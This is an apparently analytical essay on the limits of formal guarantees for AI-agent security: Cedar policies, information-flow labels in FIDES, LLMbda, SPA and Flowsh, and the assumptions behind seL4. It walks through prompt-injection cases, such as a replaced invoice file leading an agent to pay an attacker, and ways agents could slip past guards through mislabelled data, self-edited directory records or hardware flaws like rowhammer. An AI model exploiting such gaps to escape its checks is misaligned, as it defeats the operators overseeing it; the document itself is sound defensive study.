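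AWS also offers tools for analysing customers' policies. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, explains that the language's design allows an exact translation of policies into logical formulas. A solver can then search all possible requests for one with a given property. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports a Lean proof that the translation is sound and complete, so if the analysis confirms a property, it holds for every request, and if the analysis reports a violation, some request violates it. The tools detect permits with contradictory conditions, permits that add nothing to other permits, and permits that a forbid cancels entirely.

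They can also compare two versions of a policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An editor changes the exclusion so that it covers limited-edition products only in orders of more than 200 units. The analysis classifies the new version as more permissive, even though the edit adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now qualifies for the discount.

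People easily make that mistake, and the analysis catches it for every possible order. But the analysis does not check whether the facts in a request are true. It treats a request with a false date like any other, because nothing in the formula marks the date as false.

### A refund on a 120-day-old order

The same AWS post contains a refund policy with two rules. In simplified form they are:

```
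permit a refund if    amount < 500
forbid a refund if    order date + 90 days < now
```

Suppose a customer asks for a $200 refund on an order that is 120 days old, and the model enters the order date as 30 days ago. The model may have misread an email, or the customer may have lied.

| | With the true date | With the date in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the order | 120 days | 30 days |
| Order date + 90 days | 30 days ago | 60 days from now |
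| Does the forbid apply? | Yes | No |
| Decision on $200 | Deny | Allow |

The engine evaluates the forbid correctly and finds that its condition is not met. All seven theorems still hold, but the shop has paid a refund it wanted to prevent.

In discussing the discount policy, AWS explains that tool inputs come from the model's tool call and that the policies restrict them to allowed values, so the engine rejects unexpected arguments. This protects the amount. If the model writes 450, the tool pays out 450, so the engine has checked the number that takes effect. The order date, however, describes something that has already happened, and writing a different date doesn't change when the order was placed. A rule about a model-supplied input is therefore much more dependable when the input determines the effect than when it only reports a fact. The other date in the rule, the current time, is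 not a problem because time-based policies read it from a system value, according to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*.

The rule is probably best treated as an illustration, because AWS's *Schema constraints* lists text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values as types for tool inputs, but not dates. A version that took the order's age as a whole number of days would have the same weakness. The schema also prevents the shop from attaching the true date to the order. In Cedar generally, the order could be the resource, and the application could supply its date from the shop's database. But in AgentCore the resource is always the gateway, and policy writers cannot define new types of entity, so an ordinary policy receives facts about an order only through the tool's arguments or the token.

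One fix is to have the refund tool look up the date from the order number before it pays. Another is a rule about what happened earlier in the session. AgentCore supports such rules through Dogwood, an extension of Cedar (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). In a banking example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. A similar rule could allow a refund only if an earlier order lookup returned the same order number and date as the refund request. The model could then no longer invent a date, though it could still look up the wrong order.

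This repair would give the shop dates from a better source, but InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on policy sets with conditions about history, so the shop would lose the kind of check that caught the discount mistake. Somebody would also have to vouch for the facts in the event log. Dogwood's developers state that the timestamps have to be trusted and the events authenticated.

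Another weakness of session history is that the caller chooses the session ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a limit on the number of calls restarts from zero in a new session. The lookup rule avoids this problem because a new session contains no lookup, so the engine denies the refund.

### Who vouches for the customer tier?

The discount policy also depends on the customer's tier, for example "Platinum". The gateway takes the tier from the signed token, and AWS points out that the model can neither hallucinate nor manipulate it, which makes the token a much better source than a tool argument. The signature shows that the company's identity provider issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the customer is entitled to Platinum.

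The tier usually comes from a record that somebody maintains. In sample code on the AWS Security Blog, the identity provider copies a user's department from the user directory into the token, or inserts an empty string if the directory has no department for that user. AgentCore then verifies the token's signature. A clerical error in the directory would therefore reach the policy engine in a validly signed token.

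Anyone who can edit the directory can therefore set the tier, and that may include the agent. If one of its tools updates customer profiles, the agent could raise a customer to Platinum and wait for the next token, which would be genuine. The operator would need to make sure that none of the agent's tools can write the records its permissions depend on.

### Mistaken, stale, missing and agent-supplied facts

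The refund shop could give its authorization layer wrong facts in several ways:

| Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | A clerk enters the wrong year for an order |
| Stale | A customer lost Platinum status this morning, but yesterday's token still carries it |
| Missing | The customer's record has no tier |
| Agent-supplied | The model writes a false order date into the tool call |

Mistakes and staleness can overlap, since an agent can copy a stale date out of an old email, but they call for different repairs. Better data entry helps with mistakes but not with staleness, because somebody still has to update the record when the world changes.

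A fact can become outdated within moments. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the policy adds up requested transfers instead, makes it deny the third.

In Cedar, the effect of a missing fact depends on the type of rule. When a policy refers to an attribute that does not exist, evaluation produces an error and the engine ignores that policy. Ignoring a permit is safe because it leaves one less reason to allow the request, but ignoring a forbid removes a prohibition. Cedar's validator prevents such errors as long as requests fit the schema, and a careful policy writer will check that an attribute exists before using it. But a forbid with that check can still fail to apply. If a rule forbids sending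 a file "if it has a label and the label is secret", an unlabelled secret file does not meet the condition, so any broad permit allows it to be sent. A policy that permits sending only files labelled "public" would block it. The monitor built by Sankar and colleagues avoids the problem by refusing whenever a fact it needs is absent.

An operator would also want to know how often labels and tags are wrong, but the main accounts of these systems lack good figures. Disselkoen and colleagues counted bugs in Cedar, not errors in the data that applications give it, and AWS gives no error rate for the inputs and claims in its examples. The trial by Sankar and colleagues comes closest, but it counted only facts that were visibly absent or malformed.

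An average error rate could also understate the risk. Suppose the file guard protects a disk of 10,000 files, of which 2,000 are marked "temporary". Somebody still needs 100 of those 2,000, and every other mark is right. Only 1% of all marks are wrong, but the guard lets the agent delete only files marked "temporary", and 5% of those marks are wrong. If the agent deletes 50 of these files at random, it will destroy 2.5 needed files on average. An agent that deletes the largest files first could destroy more if large files are more likely to be needed.

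### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. That July, the director of the CIA told a congressional committee that nobody involved had realised the building was an embassy (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). China had already rejected the American explanation, saying that the United States must have known the embassy's location (CBS News, *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*).

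According to Tenet, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The CIA had its street address, but an air strike needs coordinates. An intelligence officer estimated them from maps, using a land navigation method that gives only an approximate position, and mistakenly identified a building about 300 metres away as the headquarters.

Officials then checked whether any embassy, hospital or other protected site stood nearby. This check resembles a forbid rule, because a strike could go ahead unless a database showed a protected site nearby. The embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still gave the old location, some four miles away. The check therefore found no protected site, which was the correct result given its data.

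US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report contained its address, but nobody entered it in the databases. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places that were not targets got little attention, and that staff saw database upkeep as unrewarding work, which was often the first to be cut. The same explanation probably applies to asset labels. A company may keep good records of the systems it works on every day and poor records of the ones an agent must never touch.

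The review was not an independent check, because reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in a database for the same target. Tenet himself called this process circular. A match showed only that people had copied the numbers correctly. The one real challenge came from an officer outside the process, who had learned of the target by chance and remembered that the supply agency was a block away. He telephoned a colleague on the targeting staff three days before the strike and tried again on the day, when the aircraft was already on its way.

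### Confidential emails in Microsoft Copilot

Unlike the embassy case, where the check worked but the data was wrong, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, made the check fail on correct data. Companies can attach a confidentiality label to an email and set policies that stop Copilot from processing it. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot's chat feature summarised such emails anyway, a problem first identified on 21 January 2026. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quotes a notice to administrators in which Microsoft acknowledged the problem.

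Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes the fault to a code error that affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, inboxes appear to have been unaffected, and a fix followed in February.

The labels were in place but were not enforced, so more careful labelling would not have prevented the failure. A proof might have, depending on what it covered. Anyone trying to prove that Copilot never summarises an email labelled "confidential" should have been unable to complete the proof for the two folders. A proof about a policy engine alone would have missed the fault if the code that read those folders never called the engine.

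Nobody had formally verified Copilot or the targeting process, so in neither case did a proof fail. But the two cases show that the two halves of the argument can fail separately. Cedar's theorems address the half that failed in Copilot, though for a different system. The half that failed in Belgrade is outside the scope of any theorem about a policy engine.

### Which safety requirements can such rules express?

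Accurate facts help an authorization layer only if someone can turn the requirement into a rule. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied how often this is possible. They call a check a "symbolic guardrail" if ordinary code performs it by logic, rather than relying on a second language model's output.

They reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 61% stated no requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. They then classified each requirement in three benchmarks by hand. Two came with written policies. Language models generated the policy for the third, which covers medical records, so it may not match what a hospital would require.

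| Agent's job | Requirements that rules can enforce | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple checks, most often a test of a tool's arguments before the call. The other five required rules about the order of events or the flow of information. This is encouraging for languages like Cedar, but all three agents do narrow jobs with a fixed set of tools. None of the benchmarks for general-purpose agents had a policy of this kind that applied across tasks.

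The requirements that rules could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, set conversation procedures, and common sense. For example, the airline's policy tells the agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to interpret what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tools would then stay blocked for a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

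They also ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails. Without them, agents broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the setting. The guardrails reduced that rate to zero, and the agents completed at least as many tasks. For the car assistant, the success rate rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because a refusal with an explanation let the agent try something else.

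The zero deserves some caution. Hong and colleagues did not measure it separately, because the guardrails reject every call that fails their checks. Some of those checks use facts from the agent, which has to fill in extra parameters for six of the 16 airline tools and six of the eight medical tools. For example, the original tool for cancelling a ticket took only a ticket number, while the guarded version also takes a user ID and compares it with the ticket's owner. The owner's identity comes from the airline's records, but the agent supplies the user ID. If an agent serving one passenger entered another passenger's ID, it could cancel that other passenger's ticket, and the experiment would count the call as safe. A tool that took the ID from the passenger's login token would not rely on the agent to supply it.

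## Can a wrapper know where its data came from?

The false order date in the refund example might have come from an email the customer wrote. An authorization layer that receives only the finished request has no record of that email. Other wrappers record which tool delivered each piece of data and track the data through the agent's work. A wrapper can detect which tool was used, but a person has to decide whether data from that tool is secret and whether to trust it.

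These wrappers mainly defend against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past attempts to keep the two apart.

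### Labels, joins and checks

Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data, works out a label for everything derived from that data, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

FIDES uses an integrity label, which marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. The labels form a lattice. This is an ordering from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted". For lists of readers, the join is the intersection, because somebody may read a combination only if they may read both parts:

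{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Nobody can tell precisely which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's reply, so FIDES gives the reply the join of the labels of everything in the conversation. Before each tool call it applies one or both of these rules, depending on the tool:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the request and its arguments are trusted.
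- Data may leave only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to her manager, and one email contains an instruction to forward a private message to a stranger. Once the model reads that email, the conversation is untrusted, so the first rule blocks the forwarding, but it also blocks the summary. FIDES avoids this by storing the emails in a variable that the planning model can't read. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary into another variable, and the planning model passes that variable on by name. Because the planning model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, a policy can require both to be trusted while accepting an untrusted message. The attacker could still spoil the summary but could not change who receives it.

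Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can change data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. They trust the user's messages, the tool descriptions and the model itself, whereas Moon and Varshney assumed nothing about the model. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data to public places. An observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Noninterference would prevent that too, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after the agent had read a secret.

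### A correct join of a wrong label

Suppose an agent merges document x, which A, B and C may read, with document y, which B, C and D may read. The result may go to B and C. But suppose x is a salary review that only B should be able to read, and somebody labeled it too broadly.

| | Readers according to the label | Readers the owner intended |
|---|---|---|
| Document x | A, B, C | B |
| Document y | B, C, D | B, C, D |
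| Merged document | B, C | B |
| May the agent send it to C? | Yes | No |

The agent sends the merged document to C, who can now read the salary review, even though the join and the check were correct and a theorem about how labels propagate still holds. The intersection kept C because both labels list C as a reader. The label on x also wrongly lists A, but this did no harm here because A is not among y's readers, so the intersection removed A.

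FIDES assumes that labels come with the data or that software can infer them. For emails, it infers the readers from the addresses of the sender and recipients. Costa and colleagues point out that an email may have been shared more widely, which would make the label too narrow and cause FIDES to block some harmless messages. A label that is too broad is more dangerous. For example, if software inferred a document's readers from its settings on a shared drive, and the owner had left it open to the whole company, the agent could send the document to colleagues who would never have looked for it.

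The security test of FIDES avoided this problem. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. Against a basic agent without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with checks, none did, after the researchers set aside three cases that they thought the benchmark had misjudged. This is good evidence that the checks work when the labels cover every place where an attacker can write. The test does not show how often a company's labels would be that complete, because the researchers based their labels on the list of attacks.

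### What the LLMbda theorem rules out

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved noninterference for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and the language has commands to extend, copy and clear a conversation with a model. Garby and colleagues wrote its interpreter in Lean and proved theorems about it, and the same interpreter calls the model when an agent runs. Cedar's proofs, by contrast, do not cover the deployed engine. As far as Garby and colleagues know, LLMbda is the first agent harness (the software around the model) whose running program has machine-checked security theorems proved about it.

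The main theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in data that a given observer may not see. A model's replies are random, so each run has a probability for every outcome, and some of the probability may belong to never finishing. The theorem states that the two sets of probabilities are compatible. This means that there is a third set, adding up to no more than 1, which is at least as large as both for every outcome. Here is an invented example in which the hidden data is a single bit:

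| What the observer sees | Probability if the bit is 0 | Probability if the bit is 1 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "no" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing, because the run never finishes | 0.2 | 0.1 | (not counted) |

The larger values add up to 1, so the runs are compatible. If the second run gave "yes" with probability 0.2 and "no" with probability 0.7, the larger values would add up to 1.2, and by the theorem no LLMbda program behaves like that. If both runs always finish, their probabilities must be identical. Otherwise the difference between them, measured as half the sum of the gaps, is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the table both figures are 0.15, so this program leaks as much as the theorem allows.

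The proof constructs the third set with a modified interpreter, which skips any computation as soon as it depends on hidden data and puts an empty value in its place. The modified interpreter never uses the hidden data, so it gives the same probabilities for both runs. Skipping work can only make a program finish more often, so these probabilities are at least as large as those of either original run.

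Such a proof rules out mistakes that are easy to make. CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes a program for the task before it sees any untrusted data, marks a variable as secret only when the program actually changes it on a secret condition. Garby and colleagues found that a program could leave a variable unchanged exactly when an account balance was high. The variable then revealed something about the balance while it was still labelled "public". In LLMbda, a program can overwrite only the conversation, and the interpreter stops any run that would change a public conversation because of a secret.

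The theorem takes the first label on each piece of data as given. LLMbda treats an unlabelled value as public and trusted, so that programmers need to mark only the exceptions. If the developer of a tool that reads web pages forgets to mark its output as untrusted, the interpreter will carry the wrong label through every later step. Garby and colleagues say that the tool library's developer "must label sources correctly and keep checks at the sinks", where sinks are the tools through which data takes effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts both the labels and the machinery that propagates them as part of the trusted computing base. LLMbda's proofs remove the need to trust much of that machinery, but users must still trust the labels.

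### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran every combination of 16 tasks and nine attacks three times with each of three models, for a total of 1,296 runs, and two attacks succeeded.

That rate, about 0.15%, makes the labels look slightly more effective than they are. The agent writes its plan before it reads any untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, such as a transfer when the user had only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Those attacks would generally have failed even without labels. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, and two out of 423 is about 0.5%.

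Both successes came from the same task and attack, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The file was correctly labelled "untrusted". But a strict rule against basing payments on untrusted data would have made the user's task impossible, so LLMbda lets a plan endorse data by relabelling it from untrusted to trusted. The plan endorsed the file's contents, and the agent paid the attacker.

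Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general. A genuine bill and a false one in the same file arrive by the same route with the same label, so the agent could tell them apart only by judging from the text that one looks suspicious. Flow control can stop the false payment only by blocking every payment based on the file, and it did stop this attack when the researchers turned endorsement off. They add that CaMeL, FIDES and a fourth system, TACIT, had similar remaining failures, in which the agent either made a payment that a document directed or merely repeated an attacker's text.

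The argument is convincing about labels, but a wrapper might still have stopped the transfer without judging the text, using an authorization rule that allowed payments only to known payees. A second theorem in LLMbda shows that no amount of endorsing data can weaken the protection of secrets. This limits the damage from a careless plan, but it didn't help here because the attacker wanted money.

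Turning endorsement off reduced the number of runs the agent completed without attacks, from 36 of 48 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The samples are small, with margins of around 20 percentage points, but some drop was to be expected because three of the 16 tasks require the agent to act on what a file says. CaMeL had a larger drop from its policy checks, completing 32 of 48 runs with the checks off and 18 with them on, using GPT-5.2.

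### Authentic origin and trustworthy content

Better evidence of origin would help against the attacker who replaced the file. If the genuine bill carried the supplier's digital signature, the agent could reject an unsigned substitute. But He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, distinguish the questions a signature can settle from those it cannot. As with the signed token that carried the customer's tier, a valid signature does not show that the signer was honest or well informed. An invoice sent from a supplier's hijacked account would pass the check.

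Nikon's image-authenticity service failed in 2025 even though its signatures were mathematically valid and came from genuine cameras. The Z6III could sign its pictures so that viewers could confirm which camera had taken them. A photographer found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would also sign a picture built from an unsigned image. Nikon suspended the service that September and revoked the certificates it had issued. The service had relied on the false premise that a signed picture shows what was in front of the lens.

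In December 2024, an attacker exploited a weakness in the automated build of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package for computer vision, and inserted code that mined cryptocurrency. Some of the malicious releases carried valid attestations, which are signed records of the repository and build process that produced a file. Unlike Nikon's signatures, these records were true, because the project's own build process had produced the files.

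Wrappers for agents can have the same problem when they assign labels by origin. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitored command line for agents, configured to label downloads from package repositories as trusted and those from other network addresses as untrusted. This is practical, since a coding agent that had to treat every package as hostile would get little done. But a poisoned release of a popular package comes from the same address as a sound one, so it gets the same label. The configuration also lets a command send confidential data anywhere if it has read only trusted data. If an agent installs the poisoned package when everything else it has read is trusted, the package could upload private files labelled as trusted without the monitor requiring approval. Kim and colleagues mention a stricter setting that removes this permission but leads to more requests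 for approval.

The origin of an instruction is even harder to establish than the origin of a package. A web browser usually has the address it loaded a script from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent often has no comparable information about an instruction, even though it may need to follow new instructions to finish its task.

### Which source premises do newer designs remove?

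Several designs from 2026 make the tracking of sources more complete. They differ in which premises they make unnecessary.

| Design | Premise it removes | Premises it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SPA | Text saved from an earlier request is safe for the planning model to read | The user's request is genuine, and the labels and limits set for each tool are right |
| Flowsh | Somebody can predict which data a command will read | Each network address deserves its one label, and the default labels for files are right |
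| Typed provenance | A claim in the agent's memory has evidence behind it | The checks on original sources work, and every statement passes through the checker |

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with agents that keep information between requests. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday she asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved the invoice without its label, Tuesday's wrapper would have no record that the invoice came from outside. SPA saves the label with the data and restores it when a later plan retrieves the data. The planning model sees only a description of the stored data, such as "invoice details", so instructions hidden in the invoice can't alter Tuesday's plan.

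SPA checks the whole plan before running any of it, and rejects a plan that would pass untrusted data to a tool that requires trusted input. It therefore rejects the payment whether or not the invoice is genuine. On AgentDojo, flow control reduced the share of tasks completed without attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the number of successful attacks from four in 949 runs to none. All four came from one banking task, which Garby and colleagues describe as an instruction to read a file and follow it precisely, so they are another case of the replaced-file problem. The reduction in attacks looks small next to the drop in completed tasks, but Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of data that lies dormant and causes harm later.

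The labels in SPA still come from the people who deploy it. They have to state how trustworthy and how confidential each tool's output is, and what the tool may receive. Girrens and Wang list these settings, along with the links between tool names and the programs behind them, as part of the trusted computing base.

For agents with a command line, Flowsh removes the premise that a person or a model can reliably predict what data will influence a command's result. Such predictions are unreliable because a short command can start other programs and read files that its text never mentions. Flowsh monitors the operating system, records each file that a command opens and each network address it contacts, and joins their labels. If the recording fails, Flowsh assigns the most restrictive label. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and stores the labels with the files, where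 the agent's commands cannot alter them. Kim and colleagues still trust the other programs on the computer not to alter the labels, although those programs can.

They tested Flowsh under the severe assumption that the attacker controls everything the model writes once the planted text has reached it. None of 40 attacks succeeded when Flowsh blocked every action that it could not show to be safe. The researchers had configured file labels to suit each task, so this result, like the one for FIDES, depends on good labels. The agent completed 88.2% of ordinary office tasks when an approver could permit blocked actions. Without an approver, it completed 58.8%, including all 18 runs that used only trusted data but only 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data.

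Giving each network address a single label is also coarse. GitHub hosts code from millions of people, and Flowsh gives all of it the same label. An operator who marks GitHub as trusted is therefore trusting strangers' code, but if the operator marks it as untrusted, Flowsh will block useful work on the company's own code. Kim and colleagues suggest that trusted hosts could supply a label with each response. That would allow finer distinctions, but the operator would then rely on the host to label its data correctly.

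He and Yu focus on what an agent says about its own past. An agent might read a document claiming that the user likes to share her files publicly. It might then save a summary and later tell her, "You asked me to share this information publicly." Their design records whether each stored item is an observed event, somebody's report, an interpretation or a guess, and which earlier items it depends on. An item that depends on a guess can never be reclassified as an observed event.

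The design also prevents repetition from passing as confirmation. Two items count as independent only if the sets of original sources behind them are both non-empty and have no member in common:

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Three summaries of one web page therefore count as one source. But if one person wrote two web pages under different names, the graph would show two origins unless somebody had recorded the connection. He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases. The rules stopped all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones, while a simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the unsafe ones. The test did not include a language model or a real memory system, so it shows that the program follows its rules but not how well they would work in an actual agent.

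Where labels would block too much, some designs ask a person to decide. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extended FIDES so that an agent can ask its user to endorse untrusted data. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but a user who endorses the wrong email releases all ten at once. The results for Flowsh with approvals assumed an ideal approver, who refused every action that an attack had influenced and allowed all the others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that people accept about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and become less attentive as the requests accumulate.

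## What does a sandbox proof assume about the machine beneath it?

Flowsh keeps its labels where the agent's commands cannot alter them, but it relies on the operating system to protect those labels. Other wrappers depend on the operating system similarly. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which program can use which part of memory and which device, so one fault there can expose a wrapper's code, labels and policy together. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from April 2026, was a fault of this kind.

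One remedy is to verify the kernel too, as a research team did for seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the jobs that need full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. That leaves about 10,000 lines of code to verify, far fewer than in Linux.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

According to seL4's developers, the main proofs establish these properties:

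- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing more.
- **Integrity:** no program can change data without permission.
- **Confidentiality:** no program can read data without permission, or infer it through the channels that the formal model includes.

The developers have also proved that one program can't interfere with another's access to resources. For some processors, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. Not every property has been proved for every processor and configuration.

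Suppose the file guard runs on seL4, with the agent, the guard and the disk driver as separate programs. The agent has permission to message the guard, and only the guard has permission to message the driver. Integrity then means the agent can't rewrite the guard's code or the marks in the guard's memory. Confidentiality means the agent can't read files the guard is holding. The kernel also supports effect exclusivity, at least for the disk, because the agent can reach the driver only through the guard.

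All of this depends on how the operator sets the permissions. If the operator mistakenly let the agent write to the guard's memory, even a correct kernel would let the agent overwrite the guard. The integrity theorem therefore requires that isolated programs have no write access to each other. The confidentiality theorem applies only between "security domains", which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately, so it doesn't cover a secret that shares a domain with the agent.

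The seL4 project has tools that let a developer describe the intended permissions in a special language, and in some configurations a verified program then sets up the system to match. These tools prevent mistakes in carrying out the description, but the description can still give the agent too many permissions.

### The published assumptions

The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* has seven entries:

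| What the proofs take as given | It would be false if, for example, ... |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors, and a similar amount on others) | the kernel left one program's data in the processor when switching to another |
| The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts the kernel in a correct state | the kernel started with part of its own memory listed as free |
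| The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | an overheated chip gave wrong results |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | the processor used an old copy of a permission that the kernel had withdrawn |
| The developers have found every condition that the kernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally | they had missed one |
| Devices that access memory directly do not misbehave | a network card overwrote part of the kernel |
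| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow | a program could work out a secret from how long an operation took |

The first two entries concern code that people can read. It comes to about 1,540 lines, much less to review than the whole kernel. The developers have reviewed this code thoroughly by hand, and they once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification. Other research groups have verified assembly code and cache management. The developers think such proofs could in principle replace all assumptions of this kind, although combining them in a single framework is still a hard scientific problem.

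The entry about memory conditions is unusual because it concerns the proof's own method. Processors translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations, and the kernel uses this translation to keep programs apart. The proofs fully cover that use, but the translation also affects how the kernel reaches its own memory. The developers worked out what the kernel must do for its memory to behave normally, then proved that it does so. The proof checker cannot check whether their list of requirements is complete, and they write that "you have to trust us" on this point.

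The seL4 proof's assumption about direct memory access is probably the hardest to meet for anyone who wants to contain an AI agent. A program normally reaches memory through the processor, which checks its permissions. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors can write to memory without that check, so a faulty driver could direct a device to overwrite the kernel even if the kernel's code has no errors. The developers state that drivers for such devices must be verified for the proof to still apply. A server that runs a language model usually has several graphics processors with large, complicated drivers. An operator could run the model on a separate machine and keep only the guard on seL4, but the guard would still need a disk and a network card. Many machines have a unit that limits which memory each device can reach, but an operator who relies on it must trust the unit and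 its settings instead of the driver.

The project's record suggests that the list identifies the right places to look for defects. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

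### A hardware model that leaves out time

The last entry in the table, that seL4's model captures every information channel, is the only assumption the developers do not believe. They write, "We know this not to be the case."

The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, but it covers only what an unauthorised program can observe in the model. The model leaves out timing but includes storage channels inside the kernel, which are places in the kernel's data where one program could leave a trace for another.

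Suppose an operation takes 3 microseconds when a secret bit is 0 and 4 microseconds when it is 1. In a model that leaves out timing, the two runs look identical and the theorem holds. On a real machine, a program with access to a clock could time the operation and learn the bit.

The theorem is still valid, but it rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. The developers regard this as normal for information-flow proofs, and seL4's summary of the proofs says that timing channels "must be dealt with empirically". So somebody has to measure the actual processor, and the results may not apply to the next chip.

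### Rowhammer and Spectre

Two hardware discoveries show how differently a false premise can affect these theorems. The first is rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in rows. As manufacturers packed the cells closer together, it became harder to keep them from disturbing one another. Yoongu Kim and colleagues found that repeatedly accessing some rows can make charge leak into or out of cells in a neighbouring row until a bit flips, even though no program has written to that cell.

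Seaborn and Dullien (2015) showed that this was a security problem as well as a reliability problem. They tested a selection of laptops and found the fault in some of them. On a vulnerable Linux machine, an ordinary program could use it to gain access to all physical memory.

Rowhammer affects the proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, because all three assume that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. If a bit changes in the kernel's code, the kernel may no longer follow its specification. If a bit changes in the tables that record which memory a program may use, the program may be able to read or alter another program's data.

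As an example of faulty hardware, the seL4 developers describe a cosmic ray that changes memory at random, after which the proof's predictions no longer apply. Rowhammer has the same effect on the proof, but it is more worrying for security because an attacker can cause the errors on purpose, and Seaborn and Dullien found that they tend to recur in the same cells. An operator who estimated the risk from the rate of accidental memory errors could therefore greatly underestimate it. The risk also depends on the agent's freedom, since an agent that can run its own code has much more control over memory accesses than one that can only ask a guard to delete a file.

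The second discovery, Spectre, became public in January 2018. Modern processors save time through speculative execution, which means predicting which instructions a program will need next and starting them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can still change what is in the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. This affects how long later memory accesses take, and researchers showed that a program could use the timing differences to learn data it had no permission to read. Many people had assumed that discarded work left nothing behind that another program could use.

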